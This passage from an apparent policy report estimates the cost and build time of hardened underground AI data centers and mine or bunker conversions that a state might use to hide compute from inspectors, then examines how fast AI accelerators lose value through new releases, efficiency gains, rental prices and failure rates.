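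### What Oracle's bunker cost

Oracle's data center in Jerusalem has the best-documented budget of any purpose-built underground data center. Globes' *Oracle to open Israel data center this summer* puts the cost at 1 billion shekels, or roughly $300 million at the exchange rate of the time. *Underground, but in the cloud* (2021), a Reuters story in Israel Hayom, gives a consistent figure of "hundreds of millions of dollars" and says the center can survive a direct hit from a rocket.

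Data Center Dynamics identifies the site as the 14,000-square-meter bunker that Bynet built. It has four floors and sits under five levels of parking and a 17-story building, which explains why some reports place it nine floors down. If the budget covers the bunker's full 8 megawatts, the cost is about $38 million per megawatt.

This happens to equal Epoch AI's figure for a surface site filled with AI chips, but the two numbers measure different things. Globes does not say whether the billion shekels include Oracle's servers. Oracle's racks also draw little power, so each megawatt takes up a lot of floor space, which raises the cost per megawatt. At the density of the compact AI site, the same space could hold about 35 megawatts, and the $300 million would come to about $9 million per megawatt, before the cost of the extra power and cooling equipment this would require.

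The budget still allows a rough check on the high case. In that case, ordinary construction and hardening together cost $24.5 million per megawatt, so an 8-megawatt bunker without computers would cost $196 million, about $100 million less than Oracle's budget. If the difference went on servers, the high case is about right. If the budget includes no servers, the high case is about a third too low, at least for a site under a building in the middle of a city.

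### Poor rock, deep cover and secrecy

Several things could push the cost above the high case, including the need for more rock support. The Norwegian Tunnelling Society describes an example at Odda, where a zinc producer stores waste in caverns of up to 300,000 cubic meters each. Excavation and transport, tunneling and rock support, and the general running of the site each account for about a third of the cost. Over three contracts, the cost of tunneling and support varied most, because crews needed more support as they moved deeper into the mountain. A state that wanted more rock overhead would face the same problem. But if tunneling and support are a third of the cost, they would have to quadruple in price for the total to double.

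Weak rock also limits the width of a hall. The Svalbard engineers had planned two halls 15 meters wide. After the rock proved unstable in a 6-meter access tunnel, they cut the width to 9.5 meters to avoid expensive support. The narrower halls also had lower roofs, and the change saved enough digging that the owner got a third hall at almost no extra cost. A data center could also use longer, narrower halls, though it would need more cable and pipe to connect them.

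A site that cannot rely on the grid needs its own power plant, which Epoch AI's figures for surface sites do not include. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that gas-fired plants for a 7.4-gigawatt cluster would cost about $8 billion, or $1.1 million per megawatt. The 100 MW example might need 160 megawatts in total, so a plant would cost about $170 million. A second plant, in case of attack or breakdown, would bring the total to $350 million. Generators inside the mountain would cost more, because they need their own halls, air supply and exhaust.

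Secrecy probably raises prices too, because it leaves the builder with fewer firms to choose from. Norconsult saw a mild version of this in Norway in 2025, when fewer suppliers of electrical equipment bid for each hydropower contract and asked higher prices. A covert project might have only one possible supplier for some jobs, and would also have to pay for vetting, guards and slower work.

A pessimistic case starts from the high case and doubles the cost of the halls and tunnels. This puts the halls at more than three times NVE's estimate, although NVE's widest error range stops at twice. The case then adds two power plants and raises the cost of everything except the computers by half to pay for secrecy. The total is about $78 million per megawatt, or $7.8 billion for the 100 MW example. This is about twice the price of the surface site, and hardening and secrecy account for half of the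 total.

Most of the extra cost of secrecy may come from the chips. If a state had to pay twice the normal price for servers and network equipment bought outside a monitored supply chain, its costs would rise by $26 million per megawatt, which is twice the hardening premium in the high case.

### Whether the cost would deter a state

Governments have spent far more than this on projects they considered vital. Berg and Ho estimate that the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and that NASA spending during the Apollo program peaked at the equivalent of $244 billion. The most expensive version of the 100 MW example would cost $7.8 billion in total. Even a 1-gigawatt site would cost $40 billion at the low price and $50 billion at the high price, spread over several years.

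Smaller economies would find the project harder to afford. A government that spent 0.4% of GDP a year for four years would need an economy of about $240 billion to pay for the surface version of the 100 MW example. For the underground version, it would need an economy of about $250 billion in the low case, $315 billion in the high case and $490 billion in the most expensive case. The computers alone would be too expensive for most of the countries that could not afford the project, and the added cost of hardening in the low case would exclude hardly any others.

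A private company would have more reason to object to paying an extra 6% to 33% for a site that does no more computing. But war can make hardening more attractive by raising the price of insurance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting with Iran began, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. At that rate, insuring the full $3.8 billion surface site would cost $190 million, close to the $230 million for hardening in the low case. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume much lower premiums in their own scenarios, 0.5% to 1% of capital cost a year. At those rates, a company would take 6 to 12 years to recover the $230 million, even if hardening removed the need for insurance altogether.

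Time is a more serious obstacle than money for both companies and governments. By the Carnegie estimate, a year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt commercial site about $550 million, more than twice the low-case premium. A government could raise its budget more easily than shorten the dig, because extra crews soon stop speeding up the work. An existing mine or bunker would also be useful mainly for saving time. In the low case, a ready-made hall with its own access tunnel would take only about $90 million off a $4 billion project, but it could remove 8 to 29 months of digging.

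## Converting existing mines, bunkers and tunnels

A state that already owned a large, dry hall in rock could open the example 100 MW site in about a year, as long as the electricity was already available there. Building the same site from scratch would take 20 to 41 months. Retrofits, which convert an existing mine, bunker or tunnel, are therefore the most direct answer to the objection that digging takes too long. But none of the conversions with published figures has 100 MW running, and the largest has far more empty space than it has power to use.

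### What an existing hall saves

An existing hall saves the builder most of the ground survey, the access tunnel, the excavation and much of the rock support. Engineers still have to inspect the rock, and they may need to replace old bolts or add concrete. But they can examine the walls directly, whereas a team planning a new site has to infer the rock's condition from boreholes.

The rest of the job stays the same. The computers draw as much power and give off as much heat as anywhere else, crews have to install the same pumps, cables and racks, and the chips are no easier to buy.

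The Norwegian company Green Mountain took under nine months to turn a bare hall in a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger into a working 2.5-megawatt data hall, with up to 150 workers on site. Digitalisation World's *Green Mountain expands its mountain hall data centre in Norway* describes the original space as "essentially a hole in the mountain" without basic infrastructure. At Lefdal, a former mine on Norway's west coast, customers typically wait about 12 months from contract to deployment, according to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025), and each hall provides 10 to 15 megawatts.

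These times fit the 12 months that the earlier schedule allows for fit-out, but they come from much smaller jobs. The 100 MW example would need seven to ten of Lefdal's halls at once, with all the equipment going in through the same entrances, which could easily take longer than a year. A newly dug site would have the same problem, so a slower fit-out would delay both kinds of site about equally.

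A builder can also dig new halls off an existing mine and use the mine for access. Intacture, a data center in a working dolomite mine in northern Italy, was built this way. The project company was formed in September 2023, according to Gpi's *A European First from Italy's National Recovery Plan* (2026), a press release from one of the owners. Crews finished digging in 2024, installed the systems during 2025 and finished testing by that December, so the site took a little over two years to design and build. It began operating in June 2026. Crews removed 63,000 cubic meters of rock, almost a third of what the compact version of the 100 MW example needs. But the site will draw only 6 megawatts at full operation, according to Provincia autonoma di Trento's *Inaugurato a Predaia il primo data center in una miniera attiva* (2026). That is 10,500 cubic meters per megawatt, even more than the Jerusalem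 bunker.

Opinions differ on whether retrofits save money. TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers* describes reusing an old mine or bunker as "significantly cheaper and faster" than building on the surface, while Data Center Richness, an industry newsletter, calls going underground expensive. Based on the figures in the previous section, the savings and added costs roughly cancel. A free hall saves the $2.5 million to $4 million per megawatt that the shell, site and land of a surface data center cost, but working inside a mountain adds $1.2 million to $4.8 million per megawatt to the cost of power and cooling. Intacture's owners and the Italian government committed over €50 million, or at least €8.3 million per megawatt. This is in the same range as ordinary surface construction, although the total may include the site's supercomputer.

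### Whether a space is usable

Many mines and bunkers would be useless for AI because they are too narrow, too wet, too hard to get equipment into, or too far from power and cooling water.

A row of racks, with its share of the aisles, takes up about 2.5 meters of width. Intacture's two main tunnels are 12 meters wide and 7 meters high, so each could hold four rows with some space left for pipes. Builders can also add floors in tall spaces, as Green Mountain did by putting a two-story concrete building in each of its six halls. Tunnels that follow a thin vein of metal ore are much less suitable. The converted mines produced olivine at Lefdal, limestone in Pennsylvania and dolomite in Italy, all of which miners take out in bulk, leaving wide chambers.

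The entrance must fit the largest piece of equipment, and AI hardware is getting larger. Mats Andersson, Lefdal's chief commercial officer, expects that in three to four years some of it will arrive in preassembled units measuring 3 by 6 by 3 meters and weighing 35,000 pounds, or about 16 tonnes. Lefdal is planning wider doors and stronger floors for these units. Trucks can carry them into a mine that has a road tunnel. If a mine has only a hoist and a narrow shaft, crews would have to do new digging or bring the equipment in as parts and assemble it underground.

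Humidity is a problem even in mines that do not flood. Euronews' *Take a look inside Europe's first underground mine* (2025) cites Giuliano Claudio Peritore, president of the Association of Italian Internet Providers, as saying that mines are generally thought to be very humid. Intacture's builders overcame this, but sealing and drying a hall takes time. The rock outside the hall also matters. Before Green Mountain moved into the NATO store, consultants assessed landslide risk and ground conditions, according to DLA Piper's *Military to Market* (2026).

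The site also needs a large power supply. With cooling, the 100-megawatt example might need 160 megawatts, far more than an ammunition store or a small quarry would have used. Capacity (2023) reported that Lefdal had 20 megawatts available until April 2023, when a connection to the regional 132-kilovolt network raised this to 80. The data center had been open for six years by then. Its region is unusually favorable, with up to a gigawatt of hydro and wind power.

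Removing heat is as demanding as supplying power, because almost all the electricity the computers use becomes heat. Rock conducts heat slowly, so the walls of a hall holding 100 megawatts of computers would soon warm up, despite the natural coolness that operators like to mention. The heat has to leave in water or air. If cooling water warms by 10°C on its way through the site, removing 100 megawatts of heat takes about 2.4 cubic meters of water a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool every 17 minutes.

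Both Norwegian sites use fjords for cooling. Green Mountain's *SVG-Rennesøy* describes pipes that bring in water at 8°C from a depth of 100 meters, and Lefdal has 12 heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each on one level of its mine. Better Buildings Solution Center's *Iron Mountain Data Centers* explains that Iron Mountain, a records storage company, built its Pennsylvania data center near a 35-acre lake inside the mine. A lake that size would not be enough to cool the 100 MW example. If it were 5 meters deep and had no inflow, 100 MW would warm it by 1°C about every eight hours.

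Finally, the pumps, heat exchangers and transformers also need space. In the compact version of the 100 MW example, they take up half of it. Lefdal uses a whole level of the mine for power and network equipment, and when it expanded its power supply, it put the transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain, in 30-megawatt modules, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center*.

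### What real conversions have achieved

The table lists the best-documented conversions. A dash marks a missing figure. Lefdal's year in the third column is when the owners announced the project.

| Site | Former use | Work began | First operation | Floor space (m²) | Megawatts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal, Norway | Olivine mine | 2015 | 2017 | 120,000 | 37 running, 43 under construction, 400 planned in all | – |
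| Green Mountain, Norway | NATO ammunition store | – | 2013 | 23,000 | 25 at most | – |
| Iron Mountain, Pennsylvania | Limestone mine | – | 2013 | 31,000 | 15.5 at most | – |
| Tencent, Guizhou, China | Natural caves, extended with new tunnels | – | 2018 | Over 30,000 in tunnels | – | – |
| Intacture, Italy | Working dolomite mine | 2023 | 2026 | About 4,000 in main tunnels | 6 at most | Over €50 million |

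Only Lefdal comes near 100 megawatts. 3i Infrastructure, an investment company that agreed in 2026 to buy a majority stake, puts the site's operating capacity at 37 megawatts, with another 43 contracted and under construction. BeBeez reports 80 megawatts already in use, but that is the sum of 3i Infrastructure's two figures, so it probably includes unfinished halls. The owners plan three phases of 80, 120 and 200 megawatts, or 400 in total, so less than a tenth of the planned capacity was running nine years after the site opened.

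This slow growth is weak evidence of how fast a government could fill the mine, because a commercial operator adds halls when customers sign contracts. A state with its own chips would have no reason to wait for customers.

The figures for the other sites need care because owners tend to advertise what a site could hold. Iron Mountain's *W. Pennsylvania data center (WPA-1)* gives a capacity of 15.5 megawatts, but a 2021 statement on Business Wire calls a similar figure the "total potential" capacity, so less may be installed. Bisnow reported a potential of 40 megawatts for the same mine, but that looks doubtful because Data Center Map's *Iron Mountain Data Centers WPA-1* lists 15.5 megawatts as the fully built-out power.

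Tencent's site is only partly a conversion. The Chinese internet company combined natural caves with new excavation, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou*, and began trial operation in May 2018, according to TechNode's *Tencent to store its most valuable data in Guizhou* (2018). The site is often said to have 300,000 servers, but China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) reports that the five tunnels hold only a sixth of that capacity, or 50,000 servers. If each drew 400 watts, which is plausible for ordinary servers, the tunnels would need about 20 megawatts.

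The four sites in the table other than Tencent's tunnels would supply about 84 megawatts in total if the three smaller ones were full. A secret 100-megawatt retrofit would be larger than all four combined.

The spaces themselves could hold more. The compact version of the 100-megawatt example uses about 400 square meters of floor per megawatt, including room for power and cooling equipment. At that density, Green Mountain's halls would hold 58 megawatts, Tencent's tunnels 75, Iron Mountain's data center 77 and Lefdal 300. With the 100-kilowatt racks described in the previous section, Tencent's and Iron Mountain's spaces would just pass 100 megawatts. Denser hardware therefore makes more old spaces large enough, provided they can get the power and cooling. Lefdal already supports liquid-cooled racks of 300 kilowatts.

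Iron Mountain has even more space. Its data center takes up only about 2% of an underground complex that the company says covers 315 acres. Most of the rest serves other purposes, such as storing records.

Lefdal also houses one of the few known AI supercomputers in a converted mine. Sigma2, a state-owned company that provides computing for Norwegian researchers, signed a contract with the mine in 2021. The government opened the machine, called Olivia, on June 17, 2025, according to Sigma2's *A New Era for Research and Artificial Intelligence in Norway* (2025). It cost 225 million kroner, or about $23 million, and began with 304 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with an accelerator from the same generation as the H100. Sigma2's *Olivia expands* reports that the machine now has 448. Olivia shows that modern accelerators work well in an old mine, but only on a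 small scale. It drew 219 kilowatts at launch, so the 100 MW example would use as much power as more than 450 Olivias.

### How much time a retrofit saves

Using a suitable existing hall removes the access tunnel and the digging from the earlier schedule, leaving the 12 months for fit-out, chips and tests. This saves 8 months if crews could have dug quickly, or 29 months at the slower pace of real projects.

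But a site can't open until it has both a hall and power:

opening time = the longer of (time to prepare the site) and (time to get power)

The next table applies this rule to four waits for power. The 18-month and 30-month rows use the Carnegie Endowment's estimates for American surface sites with on-site power and grid power, respectively. Those estimates cover the whole project, so the power may arrive somewhat earlier. The last row comes from Nexithon Technologies' *Torus Foundry Sells 12-Week Inference Blocks on Grid Capacity That Already Exists* (2026), which puts the wait for a large grid connection in the tightest American markets at close to four years.

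| Wait for power | Retrofit opens after | New site, fast digging | New site, slow digging | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months or less | 12 months | 20 months | 41 months | 8 to 29 |
| 18 months | 18 months | 20 months | 41 months | 2 to 23 |
| 30 months | 30 months | 30 months | 41 months | 0 to 11 |
| 48 months | 48 months | 48 months | 48 months | 0 |

If power takes four years to arrive, converting an empty mine saves no time, because crews could dig a new hall during the wait. If the new site also needed a year of ground survey, the slow case for a new hall would take 53 months, and converting a mine would save only five months.

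A government could put its own project at the front of the queue for a grid connection, which would bring the saving closer to the top row, but it would still need time to build lines and substations. The other way to shorten the wait is to choose a mine that already has a large power supply, such as one beside a hydropower station or a closed smelter, but that reduces an already short list of suitable sites.

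Epoch AI estimates that a 42-megawatt AI building on the surface in Norway took 18 months to build, from January 2024 to July 2025. Lefdal's usual 12 months (top row) is only six months faster, and it applies to smaller halls that already have power and cooling nearby. A retrofit can therefore put an underground site on roughly the same schedule as an ordinary data center, but it's unlikely to be much faster.

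Prefabricated equipment might shorten the last 12 months. Torus, an American company, sells 1.2 MW blocks that each hold 576 Nvidia B300 accelerators, and says they can be running 12 to 16 weeks after a customer signs. The blocks rely on existing grid capacity, so they don't help a site that is short of power. The 100 MW example would need more than 80 of them.

Teague and colleagues estimate that a new generation of chips comes out every 12 to 18 months. The largest saving, 29 months, is therefore about two generations, and the saving in the fast case is less than one.

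### Designs for quick burial

Two proposals from October 2026 would avoid both old mines and slow tunneling by burying standard equipment, though both come from companies with a commercial interest in the idea.

Traysar, which develops underground infrastructure for the American military, has a truck-mounted drilling platform called Terminus. It is working with Armada, a maker of modular data centers, to put the modules underground, according to ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026). Armada's two largest modules provide 1.77 MW and 10 MW, so the 100 MW example would need 57 of the smaller or 10 of the larger.

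So far, the companies have announced only that they will explore combining their products. ServerNews reports no burial depth, price or construction time, and it is unclear whether the 10-megawatt module would go into a drilled space. The partners want to link scattered underground sites into a network so that important military work never depends on a single location. Such a network would be poorly suited to training a large AI system.

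Renaissance, the compact American design from the previous section, is far more ambitious, at up to 1,000 megawatts. Salivio reports that the company behind it, founded in 2026, intends the site to run without grid electricity or municipal water. If that worked, it would remove the longest wait in the table above, though the site's own power plant would also take time to build. The company plans to license the design rather than build it alone, and hopes to sign its first agreements in Virginia in early 2027 if it can secure investors and permits.

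The Traysar and Renaissance proposals show that companies see a market for hardened computing, but they are weak evidence that a state could put 100 megawatts of it underground quickly today. A working site from either proposal would be a reason to shorten the estimates for new construction.

### Why few spaces would suit a cheater

Large underground spaces with good access, power and water are scarce. Data Center Post reported that executives at LightEdge and Bluebird Network, two American operators of underground data centers, said there are too few suitable mines for the design to become mainstream. This matters less to a cheating state than to the industry, because the state might need only one site. But the site would have to be suitable, on the state's own territory and unlikely to attract attention, and most countries may have very few of those.

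Many of the best spaces are also publicly known, because their owners advertise them, often with photographs and floor plans. BeBeez's *From the mushroom cloud to cloud computing* (2025) mentions data centers in nuclear shelters under Paris, Royal Air Force command stations in Britain, civil defense shelters in Germany and government bunkers in the American Midwest. TeckNexus' *Underground AI Data Centers* adds Pionen, a former civil defense shelter in Stockholm, and the site in the Alps that its operator calls Swiss Fort Knox. An inspectorate would know about all of these sites from the start.

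Unconverted spaces are harder to count. Norway's defense estates agency alone manages about 13,000 properties, buildings and structures, according to DLA Piper. Most are presumably ordinary buildings, but some could be mountain halls that few outsiders have heard of. Abandoned mines add many more candidates, although old maps, mining licenses and production records show outsiders roughly where the big ones are.

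Inspectors can apply the same tests as a builder. They could rule out every mine with narrow tunnels, no road access, no large power line nearby or nowhere to send the heat, and concentrate on the rest. Far fewer sites are suitable for a 100-megawatt project than for a 5-megawatt one, so inspectors looking for the larger project would have a shorter list.

The list would not include military tunnels that a state dug in secret. A state with a secret tunnel of the right size could skip the excavation without using a known mine. The tunnel would still need about 160 megawatts of electricity and a way to remove the heat, and a military that dug it to store ammunition or shelter troops would have had little reason to provide either.

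## How quickly AI accelerators lose their value

An H100 that works today will be just as fast in five years unless it breaks. The few published replacement figures suggest that fewer than one in a hundred break each year. But compared with the newest chips, it will be slow and use more power for the same work, and it will make up a far smaller share of the world's computing power. These changes happen at very different speeds, although people use the word "obsolete" for all of them, and a state with a secret data center would need to worry about only some of them.

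An accelerator can become obsolete in at least five ways:

- A newer model goes on sale.
- Newer chips do more work per watt or per dollar.
- Other people buy so many chips that this one becomes a smaller part of the total.
- Its rental or resale price falls.
- It breaks.

### How often new chips arrive

Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so its release dates largely determine how quickly the industry gets new chips. The table compares the date Nvidia announced each recent chip with the date customers began buying it in quantity.

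| Chip | Announced | First large sales |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper generation) | March 2022 | Late 2022 to early 2023 |
| GB200 (Blackwell generation) | March 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| GB300 (improved Blackwell) | March 2025 | Second quarter of 2025 |
| Vera Rubin | June 2024, for release in 2026 | August to October 2026 |

The Blackwell sales dates come from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates and could be off by a month or two, because Nvidia's financial quarters don't match the calendar. Rubin's date is firmer because Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had started shipping the chip but had recorded no sales by the end of its July quarter, and Rubin then brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). In its results for that quarter, Nvidia described its roadmap as "on track".

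Two full generations of Nvidia chips in a row have each lasted about two years, with an improved version in between. Teague and colleagues use 12 to 18 months per generation, which fits Nvidia's record only if the improved versions count as generations. At the two-year pace, chips bought at the start of the 41-month build described earlier would be a little under two full generations old when the site opened.

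Customers also keep buying the old generation for a while. In the third quarter of 2024, just before Blackwell arrived, they spent $23 billion on H100s and H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory). They still spent $8.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025, but only $0.6 billion in the fourth.

A state that could not buy from Nvidia would need another supplier, and China's main alternative is Huawei. In September 2026, Huawei said it would release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the Ascend 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT, the version for training, is three quarters ahead of its previous schedule, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) lists the Ascend 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029.

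These are only plans, and Huawei admits it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. When new chips are this scarce, owners have good reason to keep old ones running, so an annual release schedule is a poor guide to which chips most owners are using.

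### How much more the new chips can do

Scher and Thiergart took their figure for the yearly gain in computing power per watt, 1.6 times, from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's current figure is lower, at roughly 40% a year in *AI energy use*, the same rate as in its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

The difference between the two rates matters more as time passes. After four years, new chips would do 6.6 times as much work per watt as old ones at the higher rate, but 3.8 times at the lower one. The server ratings in the first section support the lower rate. Liquid-cooled GB200 servers do about twice as much work per watt as H100 servers and went on sale about two years later, a gain of roughly 40% a year. At that rate, a state that filled the hall two years later would get about twice the computing power from the same 100 megawatts, instead of the 2.6 times calculated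 earlier.

Performance per dollar has grown slightly faster. Epoch AI divided the computing power of all chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them and found growth of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. By the end of 2025, a dollar spent on GB300s bought 2.3 times as much computing power as one spent on H100s. These prices cover only the chips, not servers or buildings.

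Most of that growth came in one burst. Performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as Blackwell replaced Hopper. By this measure, an H100 bought in early 2023 hardly aged for 18 months, then aged very quickly. A state making one large purchase therefore does much worse buying just before a new generation arrives than just after, and an annual average doesn't show this.

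### What an old chip does badly

An old chip keeps its speed because its circuits and their switching rate stay the same. It also runs the same programs, at least until software makers drop support for it. Nvidia's main programming software dropped support for the Volta generation in August 2025, about eight years after those chips launched, but owners can keep using them with the older software.

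But an old chip can fall further behind in practice than its arithmetic speed suggests. The clearest evidence comes from AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns and counted how many agents a system could run at once without slowing below a set speed. At the easiest setting, 20 tokens (fragments of words) a second for each agent, a rack of 72 GB300 chips ran 91,507 agents per megawatt, roughly 20 times as many as the older H200s, according to Forkast.

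That ratio may overstate the gap. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s and warns that their results may have more room for improvement. Epoch AI finds a similar but smaller effect in the world's total stock of chips, where capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Memory explains much of the difference. The chips running a language model have to keep its parameters in fast memory, along with a running record of every conversation. In the coding sessions, conversations often passed 100,000 tokens, so each record was large. When the memory is full, the chip can't take on another conversation, even if its arithmetic circuits are mostly idle. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) calls this limit the "memory capacity wall" and identifies the speed of the connections between chips as the next bottleneck.

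An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Huawei's Ascend 960DT will have 288 gigabytes and read it at 9.6 terabytes a second, 2.4 times as fast as the Ascend 950, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Operators can move part of the record to slower memory or disks, but SemiAnalysis notes that the transfers must then be efficient too. Older servers also connect fewer chips with their fastest links, usually eight, compared with 72 in a GB300 rack.

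Training a model from scratch keeps the arithmetic circuits busier, so old chips probably fall less far behind new ones in that work. But developers also train models by having them attempt many long tasks and learn from the results, and a hidden site doing this would have the same memory limits as any operator of agents.

Old chips can still do a lot of this work in absolute terms. The benchmark implies about 4,600 agents per megawatt for H200s, counting only accelerator power. The accelerators in the 100 MW example draw about 54 MW. If they were H200s, which have the same power rating as H100s, the site could run up to about 250,000 agents at once. H100s would run fewer because they have less memory.

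Electricity costs are a weaker reason to retire an old chip. The A100, the generation before the H100, uses about $0.05 of power an hour, and companies still rent it out for more than $1 an hour. In an underground hall, though, the amount of power matters more than its price, because the hall can supply and cool only a fixed number of megawatts and every old chip uses some of that capacity.

### How fast a fixed stock of chips shrinks as a share of the total

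Even if chips never improved, a fixed stock of them would become a smaller share of the world's total as other people bought more. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when H100 sales took off. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

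The world's total AI computing power passed 15 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The 77,000 H100s in the 100 MW example would have been about 0.5% of that total, and about 0.2% a year later if the total grew 2.6-fold. In the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU accelerators, as much computing power as about 26 such sites.

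The largest single sites have grown even faster. In August 2024, the world's most powerful AI data center, a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, almost the same as the 100 MW example. The record reached 100,000 in September 2024 and has doubled every seven months since, according to Epoch AI. If that pace has held, the record is now about 1.4 million, and the 100 MW example has about a twentieth of the leader's computing power.

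A chip generation's share of installed computing power falls more slowly than these figures might suggest. Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips have tended to fall below half of the company's total installed computing power about four years after their introduction. That pattern comes from a period when the total grew 2.3-fold a year, slightly slower than now. Owners retire few chips within those four years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, because recent sales are so large that retirements hardly change the total.

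### What the market pays for old chips

H100 rental prices fell by more than half after 2023 and then partly recovered. Most of the prices below come from *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026). The October 2026 figure comes from *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | General market |
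| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions |

Spot and contract rents are not directly comparable, but rents on one-year contracts alone rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. Advertised prices are higher, with a median of $3.53 in October. Newer chips earn much more. In late November, the B200 rented for $9.52 an hour and the B300 for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

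The A100 has a longer price record. Amazon rented it out for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later it rents for between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Zeoli estimates that running one costs about $0.40 an hour, including space in a data center, so even an old A100 earns about three times what it costs to run. In August 2026 CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, signed an A100 contract that lasts until 2029.

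Resale prices are harder to find. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) explains that the market for used AI chips is thin, and shortages and gluts can move it sharply. One reason for the lack of sales is that lenders restrict them. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies forbid them to sell their servers in the ordinary course of business. The price of a new H100 is a rough upper limit for a used one. Epoch AI puts the new price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of only 13%, while rents dropped by more than half.

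#### Three years or six

The best-known argument about chip lifetimes is about company accounts. Companies depreciate accelerators, meaning they spread the purchase cost over the years they expect to use them. A $40,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight, so assuming a longer life makes profits look higher.

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks technology companies overestimate how long their AI chips stay useful. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, reports that Microsoft and Alphabet now depreciate some servers over four to six years, while Burry argues that Nvidia's 12-to-18-month product cycle makes their economic life shorter. Burry estimates that the industry could understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Others who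 share his view put the useful life at about three years.

The evidence for longer lives comes mainly from how long operators keep old chips in use. Google's cloud service retired its last P100s in September 2026 after about nine years, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. Zeoli says neither company retired the chips because they had stopped working. Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use. According to Zeoli, the popular claim that accelerators last one to three years under heavy use comes from a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet employee.

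Most of the people who argue that accelerators have long useful lives have a financial interest in the claim, since they own, sell or lend against the chips. Rental prices are also high partly because of a shortage, which Nvidia's Rubin chips may ease. Retirement dates are stronger evidence, because cloud companies would not give accelerators scarce space and power for eight years if they were worthless after three.

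Both sides can be partly right, because chips earn most of their money early. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, would earn about $101,000 over six years after running costs, half of it in the first two years. Lenders seem to accept this pattern too. They typically want chip-backed loans repaid within three to five years, yet CoreWeave's lenders accepted a six-year depreciation schedule. So a six-year life can be accurate while equal yearly depreciation charges still overstate the profits of a fast-growing company.

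### How often chips break

The most widely quoted failure figures come from Meta, which trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days the company recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Faulty accelerators caused 148 of them, and faults in the accelerators' memory caused another 72.

Together, these two causes amount to about nine interruptions a year for every hundred chips. Meta counted the times a job stopped, and engineers can fix many of the causes without replacing anything, so this is not a 9% annual failure rate for H100s, as some people have taken it to be. Teague and colleagues list the most common problems in large clusters, and several need only a restart or a few minutes of manual work.

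| Fault | Usual repair | Spare part? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error in an accelerator | Switch to a spare row of memory and restart | Rarely |
| Unstable optical transceiver (the plug that turns electrical signals into light) | Unplug it and plug it back in | If the fault returns |
| Dust on an optical fiber | Clean it | No |
| Accelerator that its server can no longer detect | Restart the server, then test the chip | If the fault returns |
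| Dead accelerator or network switch | Replace it | Yes |

Newer data come from direct counts of replacements. Zeoli reports that technicians replaced six accelerators in Delta, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The yearly replacement rates are 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for H100s.

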